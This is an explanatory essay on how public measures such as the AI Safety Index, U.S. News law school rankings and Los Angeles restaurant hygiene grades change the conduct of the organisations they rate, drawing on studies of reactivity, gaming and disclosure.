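# How rankings, leaderboards and AI safety scorecards change what they measure

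## What public measures are and what reactivity means

Public measures are published scores, grades and ranks that let outsiders compare organisations or products. Magazines rank universities, campaign groups grade companies, and researchers maintain leaderboards of AI models' test results. The people and organisations on these lists tend to change what they do in response to their place, which sociologists call reactivity. People disagree about whether reactivity does good, does harm or mostly produces paperwork. The disagreement now matters in practice for AI, where several groups publish assessments of how seriously companies take safety.

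In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Meta a D, or 1.10 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, which put it sixth of eight companies. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year, with grades assigned by a panel of reviewers. In the next edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Meta got a D+ (1.32) and came fourth of nine. Between the two editions, Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, which is a developer's public policy on what dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. It had also run more tests and answered the Institute's questionnaire, which it had skipped the time before. But the Institute had added two items to the 35 it scored previously, and two reviewers had left the panel while one had joined. A reader therefore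 can't tell how much of the rise from 1.10 to 1.32 comes from safer conduct, how much from better documentation, and how much from the changes to the items and the panel.

### Ratings, rankings and the rest

People use the words for these measures loosely. A rating gives each subject a grade or number, and in principle everyone can get an A, whereas a ranking puts the subjects in order, so somebody has to come last. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder stress in *Rating the Rankings* (2009) that one university can rise in a ranking only if another falls.

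The AI Safety Index is a rating that also yields a ranking, and a company's rank can change even when its score doesn't. xAI and Z.ai, the companies just above Meta in December, both scored lower in July (0.65 and 0.88). If Meta's score had stayed at 1.10, Meta would still have climbed from sixth to fourth. Its change in rank is therefore not evidence that it improved, though its change in score is some evidence, subject to the worries above.

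A scorecard is a published assessment of an organisation against a list of indicators. An indicator is one scored item, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. An index is a scorecard repeated over time. The usual measure in machine learning is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. A leaderboard is a public table that orders models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. The rater is whoever designs and publishes any of these measures. One measure can also influence another. For example, the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade in 2026 partly by looking at Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

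Nearly all of them rely on commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one common measure so they can be compared. In the July index, each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each of six domains and then averaged the domains. A single grade is convenient but loses a lot of information. Anthropic's overall C+ blends a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, so someone who cares mainly about existential safety learns little from the overall grade.

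### Rating a model and rating a company

Benchmarks and leaderboards measure a model's outputs. An evaluator gives the model prompts or tasks and scores what it does. Scorecards mostly measure what a company does, or what it reports doing, and raters base their scores on policies, technical reports, news stories and survey replies. If a company retrained its model and changed nothing else, a measure of outputs would change, whereas rewriting only its whistleblowing policy would affect just a measure of company practice.

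The term "AI safety" covers both what a company does, such as testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and what its models are like, such as whether they have those capabilities. The two are easy to confuse, but a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Alibaba Cloud's models did better on safety benchmarks than the Institute's reviewers expected. The company got a C- in the domain that includes those benchmarks, an F for risk assessment and a D- overall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

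Some newer measures rate only models. One, described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Whitehead reported large differences, with open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) doing worst. The AI Safety Index covers both models and companies. Four of the nine indicators in its "current harms" domain are benchmark results for each company's flagship model, and most of the other indicators concern company practice.

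Reactivity takes different forms for benchmarks and scorecards. A developer can train a model with a known benchmark in mind, while a company can write a policy with a known scorecard indicator in mind. Benchmark results are also easier to check. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, but an outsider usually can't see whether employees follow a policy. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true.

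### Reactivity and the ideas people confuse it with

*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007), a study of law school rankings, gives the standard account of reactivity. It defines reactivity as the idea that "people change their behavior in reaction to being evaluated, observed, or measured". Research methodologists already had the concept, and Espeland and Sauder used it to examine how public measures cause change, including unintended change. The definition is deliberately broad and overlaps with several better-known ideas.

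The Hawthorne effect is a response to being studied. It is named after a Western Electric telephone factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago, where output rose between 1924 and 1933 among a group of workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research programme. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe a more recent example in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*. In a 2015 French trial, they put posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms to encourage flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both arms of the trial while public health data pointed to a fall, which made them wonder whether the trial itself had changed behaviour.

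The Hawthorne effect is generally smaller and less consistent than its fame suggests. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to detect it, nearly all in health research, and 12 of them reported some statistically significant effect. Across the studies that could be pooled, the odds of the behaviour being measured were about 17% higher among people who were studied or observed in some way. In the five pooled randomised trials, the odds were 6% higher, with a margin of error that included no effect. The reviewers doubted that there is a single Hawthorne effect. If observation alone has so little effect, strong reactions to public rankings are probably due more to what depends on them, such as applicants, money and jobs.

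In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law, that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. Where superiors judged police by this rate, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he hadn't committed. This made the clearance rate less accurate and the sentencing less just. In Chicago, by contrast, people trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote had far more elaborate safeguards. Campbell thought they were right to, because for decades nobody had gained jobs or power from the census.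 He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the narrower claim that a measure loses its value as a measure once people use it as a target. Soviet factories are the usual example, and Campbell used them too. The total weight of a factory's output had been a reasonable measure of its productivity. When planners made weight the official goal, a nail factory did best by making its largest nails, and weight no longer indicated how much useful output it produced.

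Both laws predict that something will go wrong, but reactivity does not imply this. A company that responds to a poor grade by hiring a competent security team has reacted to measurement, and its next grade may be just as accurate as the last.

Gaming is a kind of reaction that raises a score without improving the quality the score is supposed to track. Espeland and Sauder describe a college that offered new graduates $5 sandwich vouchers in return for $1 donations. The college accepted a loss on each gift to raise its alumni giving rate, which counted in its ranking.

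Many cases are harder to judge than that one. Campbell discusses an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors earned fees according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, which scandalised most observers. But people still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests. The contractors could also argue in their defence that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that one test. Anyone who accepts that definition can't accuse them of gaming, because raising the score was the whole goal. A charge of gaming therefore always depends on a view of what the score was for, which raters don't always state.

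Performativity is the reverse of Goodhart's law. A model or theory is performative when people's use of it helps make it true. In the usual example, options traders in 1970s Chicago began using sheets of prices computed with the Black–Scholes formula, and as they traded on those prices, market prices moved closer to the formula's.

Rankings can do something similar through a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief or prediction that leads people to act in ways that make it true. According to Espeland and Sauder, a tenth of a point on a single criterion can decide which tier a school falls into. Two schools that far apart may be practically the same. If strong applicants and donors then choose by tier, the schools will differ a few years later. The ranking will look more accurate than it did at first, but only because people acted on it.

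### Why raters want a reaction

Scientists who study behaviour usually prefer that their subjects don't react to being studied, but most raters want those they rate to react. The Future of Life Institute states in its summary of the 2026 index that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" by making companies' practices visible and comparable. The index would fail in this aim if no company responded to its grades.

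The Institute also advises the companies it grades. The December 2025 edition listed ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", and Meta's list included completing the questionnaire. Meta then completed it. Taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators under information sharing, so the reply counted directly toward the grade. This doesn't seem to be gaming, at least not obviously, because the reply is public and getting such documents published was part of what the Institute wanted. But the reply is still disclosure, and it would have counted even if nothing else at Meta had changed.

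### Four views, and where they part

Researchers hold roughly four views of what public measures do. One is that rankings remake the institutions they cover, because staff come to plan, spend and judge themselves by the ranked criteria. Another is that public ratings improve conduct, because organisations with poor marks fix real problems to avoid embarrassment or lost business. A third is that scores cause displacement, a shift of effort from unscored to scored work. Sceptics of all three think scorecards change little, because organisations ignore them or practise decoupling, which means adopting a policy for show without changing daily practice.

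State-of-the-art chasing, a machine learning term for something close to displacement, is research that aims to beat the best published benchmark score and often sacrifices understanding or usefulness to do so.

These views can all be right somewhere. The same scorecard might push one company to fix a real fault, and another to move its best people onto documentation. But in any given case they lead to different expectations, and they part on a handful of questions:

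- Is the change real, and did the score cause it? Meta's fuller safety framework could be a response to its D. However, the Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks at a time when legal deadlines in the US and the EU were approaching. The law may have done the work.
- What does it cost in unscored work? The index has no indicator for how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this, and its authors accept that it may undervalue safety culture. A company that took staff off such work to write policies could see its grade go up.
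- Does the score track what matters? Meta's grade for its safety framework rose from D+ to C- in the same edition in which reviewers found that Meta, like the three leading companies, had weakened its earlier pledge to pause development if it came near certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put that retreat in its headline. Meta also went down, from D+ to D-, in the domain meant to cover demonstrated outcomes. But that is where the Institute had put its two new indicators, so the fall is no easier to interpret than the rise.
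- Does any audience act on it? University administrators respond to rankings because applicants, alumni and employers read them. With AI safety grades it is much less clear who plays that part. Customers, job applicants, investors and regulators are all candidates, and a company that expects none of them to care has little reason to react at all.

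## The view that rankings remake institutions: law schools

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has published a ranking of American law schools since 1990, and applicants, employers, donors and university presidents follow it closely. Espeland and Sauder's view that rankings remake institutions comes largely from studying this ranking. They set out the argument in *Rankings and Reactivity*, extended it in *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009) and developed it at length in a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016).

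Espeland and Sauder rely mainly on interviews, many from the early 2000s. Sauder and Lancaster (2006) drew on the same material in *Do Rankings Matter?* and counted 135 in-depth interviews with deans, admissions and career-services directors, and professors at more than 50 schools. Espeland and Sauder's book draws on over 200, including some with students. The two also visited schools, went to professional meetings and recruiting events, and read what applicants wrote to each other online.

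### How U.S. News computed the ranks

In 2003 the U.S. News ranking combined 12 measures. Ratings of the schools by academics and practitioners counted most, at 40% of the total. Much of the rest came from entering students' undergraduate grades and their scores on the LSAT, the standard admission test, which runs from 120 to 180. Graduates' employment, spending and results on the bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, made up most of what was left. These weights come from Sauder and Lancaster. U.S. News has since rewritten the formula, and the 2025 weights listed by TaxProf Blog (2025), a news site on legal education, are very different.

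| Component | Weight in 2003 | Weight in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among practitioners | 15% | 12.5% |
| Median LSAT score | 12.5% | 5% |
| Median undergraduate grades | 10% | 4% |
| Acceptance rate | 2.5% | 1% |
| Employment at graduation | 6% | none |
| Employment nine or ten months later | 12% | 33% |
| Bar exam passage | 2% | 25% |
| Spending per student | 11.25% | none |
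| Student–faculty ratio | 3% | 5% |
| Library (volumes, later librarians) | 0.75% | 2% |

U.S. News added up each school's points and rescaled the totals so that the top school had 100. It then numbered the top 50 and split the remaining 130 or so into three equal tiers, listing the schools in each tier alphabetically.

The official weights are a poor guide to what moved a school up or down. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1998 study by Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton, commissioned by the Association of American Law Schools, which found that the median LSAT score of the entering class could by itself explain 90% of the differences in rank. A measure only separates schools if they differ on it, and LSAT scores vary widely and tend to rise with reputation and graduate employment. So a dean who worried about LSAT scores more than their 12.5% weight seemed to justify probably understood the formula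 correctly.

### How small differences become real

Law schools' total scores followed roughly a bell curve, and U.S. News drew the lines between its upper tiers in the crowded middle, where schools were most alike. In an average year, about 68% of the numbered schools changed rank. Of the 130 schools that were not in the top 50 throughout the period Sauder and Lancaster studied, only 29 stayed in the same tier, 18 of them in the bottom one. Sauder and Lancaster regard most of this movement as statistical noise.

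Espeland and Sauder's first mechanism, the self-fulfilling prophecy, starts with that noise. A trivial fall in its total score drops a school a tier, which puts off applicants and donors. The next entering class then has lower test scores and the school has less money, so its total falls again, this time because of real changes at the school. One administrator whose school had dropped to the third tier described this cycle: "So we get less-good students. So it just circulates."

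Past rankings may also affect new ones through the reputation surveys. Hardly anyone knows 180 law schools well enough to rate them, and Espeland and Sauder argue that people rely instead on what they remember of past rankings. If that is right, up to 40% of a school's score in 2003 came partly from its earlier scores.

The evidence for this second route is weaker. A 2001 study by Richard Schmalbeck, which Sauder and Lancaster discuss, found that law schools' reputations were durable, and that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the next year's survey. Recent figures fit this finding. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) lists both ranks for 194 schools. Berkeley is 5th in reputation among academics and 16th overall, Texas A&M is 48th and 22nd, and Baylor is 93rd and 34th. If academics copied the overall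 ranking, these gaps would be much smaller. One year's figures can't rule out that academics copy it slowly, over decades.

### One line for every school

The second mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different things on a single scale. Some law schools send most of their graduates to large corporate firms, while others train lawyers for one city, teach working people in the evening, or prepare students for public-interest work. Before the ranking, a dean could describe one of these other schools as a different kind of place. The ranking put all the schools on one scale, so a school with a different purpose now looked better or worse than the rest.

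Academics rank the law school at Howard, a historically Black university, 52nd, but it ranks 117th overall under the 2026 formula. They rank the City University of New York's law school, whose stated mission is public-interest law, 102nd, but it is 171st overall. Some of each gap may reflect weaker job or bar results, which matter to students. But a reader who sees only the overall rank can't tell whether a school is performing poorly or pursuing different goals.

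Espeland and Sauder also think commensuration changes which schools a law school compares itself with. A number makes every school comparable with every other, including schools in distant states that recruit different students. A dean then has reason to study a school ranked three places higher and copy what put it there. If enough schools do this, they become more alike, and a single ranking describes them better than it did before.

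Some people in legal education welcomed this. One dean told the interviewers that before the rankings a dean "could pontificate about how great his program was", and that the numbers made it harder to fool people. He compared the ranking to a consumer magazine's car reviews and called himself an outlier. The law professor Russell Korobkin argued that accuracy hardly matters, because the ranking's real use is to bring the best students and the best employers to the same schools. This defence is unusual because it accepts that the ranking is a self-fulfilling prophecy and treats that as its purpose. Whether one agrees depends mostly on whether a ranking should sort people or tell them which schools teach well.

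### Money, work and gaming

Espeland and Sauder group the effects on schools into a redistribution of resources, a redefinition of work, and gaming.

Financial aid is the clearest example of rankings redirecting money. Deans reported a shift from need-based to merit-based scholarships, and in practice merit often meant test scores. The ranking formula encouraged this by using the median LSAT score. Schools had a reason to pay for applicants a point or two above their current median, and how far their weakest students fell below it made no difference. Schools also spent much more on marketing, including glossy brochures mailed to the people who filled in the reputation survey. These brochures don't improve anyone's legal education, and if every school sends them, they probably don't change any school's rank either.

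William Henderson and Andrew Morriss studied how high-scoring students moved between law schools in the rankings era. In *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, they describe the whole competition as a positional arms race, in which schools outside the elite pay for costly strategies while elite schools build on their existing advantage. Students pay for this competition through higher tuition.

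Staff's work changed too, most visibly in career offices, where people who used to advise students came to spend much of their time getting employment figures as high as possible by tracking down every graduate who hadn't reported a job. Admissions staff had less freedom to take promising applicants with low scores. One official quoted in *Engines of Anxiety* said that schools near the top worried most about this, because they expected to drop in the rankings if they let scores slip for the sake of diversity. Deans described pressure from university presidents, who cited trustees and alumni.

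Schools' strategies for gaming the rankings are easier to document because insiders wrote them down. In 2002 Dale Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several in the association's newsletter. Schools encouraged applications from people with no chance of admission, so that rejecting them would make the school look more selective. They also temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates, which raised their employment rates.

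Another item on Whitman's list depended on when U.S. News counted students. The formula used the first-year class's scores, so a school could keep that class small and high-scoring, then fill the empty seats a year later with transfer students from other schools. Until 2009, U.S. News also left part-time students out of the median scores, and some schools steered applicants with low scores into part-time study. This would raise a school's median even if the same people attended and earned the same degree.

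Including spending per student in the rankings encouraged creative accounting. Alex Wellen reported in the New York Times article *The $8.78 Million Maneuver* (2005) that the University of Illinois's law school had valued its students' access to online legal databases at $8.78 million, an estimate of the market price. The school paid a small fraction of that.

Some schools made numbers up. In 2011 Villanova's law school disclosed that it had knowingly reported false LSAT scores and grades to the American Bar Association, the body that accredits law schools. Later that year an investigation found that Illinois had inflated its figures for several entering classes, publishing a median LSAT score of 168 for one class when the true figure was 163. The Association publicly censured both schools and fined Illinois $250,000.

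Schools outside law also gave U.S. News inaccurate data. In 2021 a jury convicted Moshe Porat, a former dean of Temple University's business school, of fraud for sending false data to U.S. News, which had ranked the school's online MBA first. A year later Columbia University admitted errors in its data for the undergraduate ranking after Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician there, publicly challenged the figures. U.S. News then moved Columbia from 2nd to 18th.

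These cases show how much a few people valued a rank, since they risked their careers for it. They don't show how common falsification was, because most came to light when someone inside the university looked, and falsification at a school where nobody looked would have gone unreported.

### Why schools could not keep the ranking at arm's length

Organisations often deal with outside demands by decoupling, which means complying only on paper. *The Discipline of Rankings* examines why law schools didn't manage to do this with rankings, although they clearly wanted to. From 1997, everyone who registered for the LSAT received a letter protesting against the rankings, and by 2003 the deans of 178 of the 186 accredited schools had signed it. Yet many of these deans kept adjusting their budgets to suit the rankings formula.

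Sauder and Espeland explain this with two ideas from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, the first of which is surveillance. The ranking comes out every year and anyone can read it, so a dean has to expect questions about it from trustees, students and donors. Staff start to watch the numbers themselves well before anyone asks about them. One dean described colleagues who dismissed the rankings as "a bunch of hooey" until the school's rank fell and the trustees asked why they should give it more money.

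The other idea is normalisation. The formula implies a picture of a normal law school and measures how far each school falls short of it. People inside the schools gradually adopt this picture, even if they dislike it, and then nobody outside needs to pressure them. They feel proud when their school rises and ashamed when it falls, even when they know the change is noise.

Two features of the U.S. News law school ranking made it unusually hard to escape. It covered every accredited school, while rankings in most other fields stopped at the top 25 or 50. It also had no serious rival, so a law school that ranked badly could not point to a better result elsewhere. Business schools, by contrast, appear in several competing rankings, and one that does badly in *Business Week* can advertise its place in the *Financial Times*. When rankings disagree, readers can also see more easily that the results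 depend on weights somebody chose.

### Testing the claim with admissions data

Sauder and Lancaster tested part of the argument statistically. They combined the rankings with admissions figures that schools published from 1996 to 2003 and checked whether the same school attracted more applicants after a good rank than after a bad one. Comparing each school with itself removes the effect of anything that stays fixed, such as its location or whether it is public. They also adjusted for school size and for changes that affected all schools in a given year.

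For a school in the top 50, they estimated that moving up one place:

- brought about 19 more applications;
- raised the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more by 0.13 percentage points;
- raised the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points;
- lowered the share of applicants the school accepted by 0.2 points.

All four effects were statistically significant. Tuition didn't change with a school's rank within the top 50. Tiers had less consistent effects. Being in the top tier added about 177 applications compared with being in the bottom tier, but application numbers did not differ significantly among the three lower tiers.

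The University of Wisconsin's law school fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, and its applications dropped from 1,915 to 1,536 the following year. Applications to top-tier schools were falling by about 9% at the time, which would account for roughly 170 of the 379 it lost. The other 200 or so could well be due to the fall in rank, although one school is weak evidence for a general effect.

For a ranking to be self-fulfilling, the change in applicants it causes must in turn affect the school's rank. Sauder and Lancaster found that a one-point rise in the share of high-scoring applicants predicted a rank about half a place better, given the school's previous rank. Multiplying their estimates suggests that a school that falls ten places loses about 1.3 points of that share, and then falls roughly another 0.6 of a place as a result. They call this a spiral, but in a true spiral each loss would be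 at least as large as the one before, and here the second is less than a tenth of the first. Donors, employers and faculty recruitment could add to the effect, but the study didn't measure them.

Later studies also point to modest effects on students. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) describes an analysis of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017. In that analysis, rankings mattered to students at the very top, among Harvard, Stanford and Yale, but much less at lower-ranked schools. The law professors Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan Jr. compared changes in schools' ranks with the next year's changes in a ranking based on students' actual choices. They found no strong correlation in any year, according to Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024).

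This conflicts with Sauder and Lancaster less than it seems to. Schools can gain an average of 19 extra applications per place without a strong correlation appearing, because ranks and enrolments both fluctuate from year to year. But the lack of a strong correlation does count against the idea that small changes in rank quickly transform a student body.

Sauder and Lancaster's design also compares schools only with each other, so it can't detect any effect the ranking had on all of them at once. In-state tuition in their data rose by about $5,700 between 1996 and 2003, and their method treats the whole increase as a difference between years. If the ranking had set off an arms race that raised costs everywhere, as Henderson and Morriss believe, this test would miss it. Most of the changes Espeland and Sauder claim, including those to career offices and scholarship budgets, also occurred across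 the whole field.

The evidence for those changes is mainly the interviews. Interviews are good evidence of how a decision was made, for instance that an admissions committee rejected an applicant because of the median. Some interviewees described practices that reflected badly on their own schools, which makes their accounts more believable. But there was no group of unranked law schools for comparison, and deans had an obvious motive to blame U.S. News for unpopular choices.

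Falling applications also put pressure on law schools. Sauder and Lancaster's estimates imply that a typical school received about 630 fewer applications in 2000 than in 1996. Schools might well have responded by spending more on brochures and merit scholarships even without rankings. Rankings are probably one of several causes of the general growth in marketing and merit aid. They are a better explanation for practices that make sense only because of the U.S. News formula, such as moving low-scoring students into part-time programmes that it didn't count.

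### The boycott and what came of it

Yale, which had come first in every edition of the U.S. News law school ranking, announced on 16 November 2022 that it would no longer take part. Harvard withdrew the same day and Berkeley the next. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* lists Stanford, Columbia and Georgetown as having withdrawn by 19 November. Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Law School Ranking* reports that 12 of the 14 schools that traditionally lead the ranking boycotted the next edition.

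Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, complained that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid. The University of Pennsylvania objected to a method it called "unnecessarily secretive", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026). U.S. News defended itself by arguing in a full-page newspaper advertisement that students facing rising tuition needed reliable information. According to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*, its executive chairman, Eric Gertler, suggested that top schools were boycotting the rankings because they wanted room to admit students with lower scores if the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action, which it later did.

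U.S. News kept ranking the schools that had left. It relied more on data the American Bar Association publishes, and it changed the formula. Since 2003, the weight on reputation has fallen from 40% to 25% and the weight on admissions figures from 25% to 10%. Jobs and bar results now make up 58%. The formula no longer includes spending per student, the item behind Illinois's $8.78 million.

The new formula answers some of the critics' complaints, since graduates presumably care more about getting a job than about how much their school spent on databases. It also gives schools new things to optimise. A dean quoted in Spivey Consulting's *U.S. News Significantly Reduces the Weight of LSAT/GRE & GPA* predicted that schools would put more effort into employment and bar passage and less into admissions. A school could raise its bar passage rate by teaching better, by drilling students for the exam,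 or by turning away applicants who might fail it.

School-funded jobs show how hard it is to write a rule that separates good conduct from gaming. A one-year post that a school pays for may be a fellowship at a legal aid office, or a way to count an otherwise unemployed graduate as employed. U.S. News now gives such jobs partial credit, depending on their other features (TaxProf Blog, 2026).

Small differences still have large effects. Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) reports that Yale lost first place in April 2026 for the first time since the ranking began. Yale had shared the position with Stanford for the previous three years. The Law Reporters' *Stanford Overtakes Yale to Claim Top Spot* (2026) attributes the fall partly to Yale's employment rate, which slipped from 95.5% to 94.9%. Yale has around 200 law graduates a year, so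 the drop amounts to about one person.

Further down the rankings, Miami and Louisville each rose 22 places in one year and Cleveland State fell 15, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* (2026). The schools moved this much even though U.S. News had begun averaging job and bar exam results over two graduating classes.

The ranking has probably lost prestige since the boycott, though that is only one way to judge whether the boycott weakened it. When the test-preparation company Kaplan asked admissions officers whether the ranking had lost prestige over the previous couple of years, 51% said yes in 2023, 62% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren't Useful Anymore to Applicants*, a Bloomberg Government column, suggested that the changes in method could be read as an admission that the ranking was at risk of becoming obsolete.

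But schools have not gained much freedom from it. Of the 198 accredited schools, 157 responded to the latest U.S. News survey. One admissions officer quoted in Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip on Legal Academia's Soul* (2026) feared that opting out could hurt a highly ranked specialty programme. Kaplan's Krystin Major said in the same article that the rankings can still affect recruitment, donations and the job security of a school's leaders.

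Schools that withhold data also affect the U.S. News ranking less than they once would have, because it now relies more on public data. In a March 2026 post carried by TaxProf Blog (2026), the law professor Derek Muller estimated that about 75% of the information behind the coming ranking was already public. The remaining quarter matches the weight of the two reputation surveys, and a school can't withdraw its results from those because other people supply the ratings. Pennsylvania, which said in 2022 that it would stop submitting data, came fourth in 2026.

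## The view that public ratings improve conduct

People who favour public ratings accept that organisations chase scores, but think this is useful when the easiest way to raise a score is to behave better. A restaurant that wants a better hygiene grade will usually have to clean its kitchen, whereas a law school can raise its median LSAT score by offering scholarships to high scorers, without teaching any better.

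Supporters argue that public ratings improve conduct by giving customers information they lack. A restaurant's manager knows far more about the state of the kitchen than the customers do. If customers can't tell a clean restaurant from a dirty one, the clean one earns nothing extra, and managers have little reason to spend money on hygiene. A credible public grade narrows this gap in knowledge, so clean restaurants start to earn more. Campaigners have applied the same reasoning to technology companies, for example through the Ranking Digital Rights index and public audits of face recognition systems.

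### How a published score could change conduct

Buyers are the most obvious source of pressure. If enough of them avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, its owner loses money until the grade improves. Investors may also avoid a company with a poor rating, because they object to its conduct or take the rating as a warning of fines and clean-up costs. Regulators can use a published comparison to decide whom to inspect first, and to argue that a standard is achievable because some companies already meet it.

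Ratings also create pressure inside the organisation. Managers dislike ranking below their peers, even if no customer has noticed. An employee who has spent years asking for better equipment can point to a poor grade, which the board may find harder to ignore than another request.

Ratings can also turn vague duties into specific tasks. A manager told to keep a hygienic kitchen has to guess what that means. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) describes how hygiene inspectors in Los Angeles started from 100 points and took off five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet.

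All of this is plausible, but a study that finds better conduct after a rating usually can't show which of these people caused the improvement.

### Social pressure on governments

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons extend the argument to states. They study "global performance indicators", regular public ratings or rankings of countries such as the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In their account, much of the indicators' influence comes from repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputation. Opposition parties and activists can use a poor rating against the government at home. Officials feel embarrassed in front of their foreign counterparts. Investors and aid donors may also respond, or a government may fear that they will.

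Kelley and Simmons tested the view that public ratings improve conduct in *Politics by Number* (2015), using the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers by how well their governments fight it. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when they were on its "watch list".

A new criminal law is a real change in policy, but the State Department also looks for such laws when it assigns tiers, so the result shows an improvement in a scored item. It doesn't show whether fewer people were trafficked, which is much harder to determine because traffickers hide their victims. The pressure also wasn't purely social, since a country in the lowest tier can lose some American aid.

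### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards. From 16 January 1998, inspectors issued a card after every inspection, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and just the score for anything lower. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities decided when to make restaurants display the card, and display was voluntary until then.

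Jin and Leslie combined every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales tax records and with hospital admissions across California. Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90, mostly because the scoring rules changed. The county dropped a subjective element in July 1997, which added about 8 points, and revised its list of violations in March 1998, which added about 2. Jin and Leslie attributed another 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to mandatory cards.

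Voluntary cards had nearly as large an effect, at 3.25 points. One explanation is that restaurants with good grades display them anyway, which makes customers suspicious of those that don't. But restaurants may have been preparing for their city to make display compulsory, and Jin and Leslie warn against drawing strong conclusions from the similarity.

Customers responded too. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Mandatory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or about $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. They raised it by 0.7% at restaurants with a B and lowered it by 1% at those with a C.

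Some of the rise in scores probably came from more lenient inspections. After the cards came in, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie thought that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. To find out whether kitchens were cleaner, they looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that nearly always come from food. These fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. They estimated with a statistical model that mandatory cards reduced these admissions by about 20%, and concluded that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the reduction, which suggests that kitchens also became cleaner.

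Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the health finding was published. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates they identified. CityHealth's guide for local policymakers, *A, B, or C?*, supports grading with a similar figure, a 13.1% fall in hospitalisations in Los Angeles.

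Ho and colleagues had believed the finding. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and the surrounding county, with hospital admissions as a main outcome, they discovered that admissions fluctuate so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They wondered how anyone had detected an effect in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the series to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more common than admissions. The longer series shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in the south of the state around 1994. Its main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. By 1997, before any restaurant had a grade card, reported salmonella in Los Angeles had fallen from 25.2 to 20.0 cases per 100,000 people. Northern California had escaped the outbreak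 and had no such peak to fall from, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the cards look effective.

To check this, Ho and colleagues ran the original model on the other counties of Southern California, as though those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, yet the estimated effect was about the same size. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants at all, reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles.

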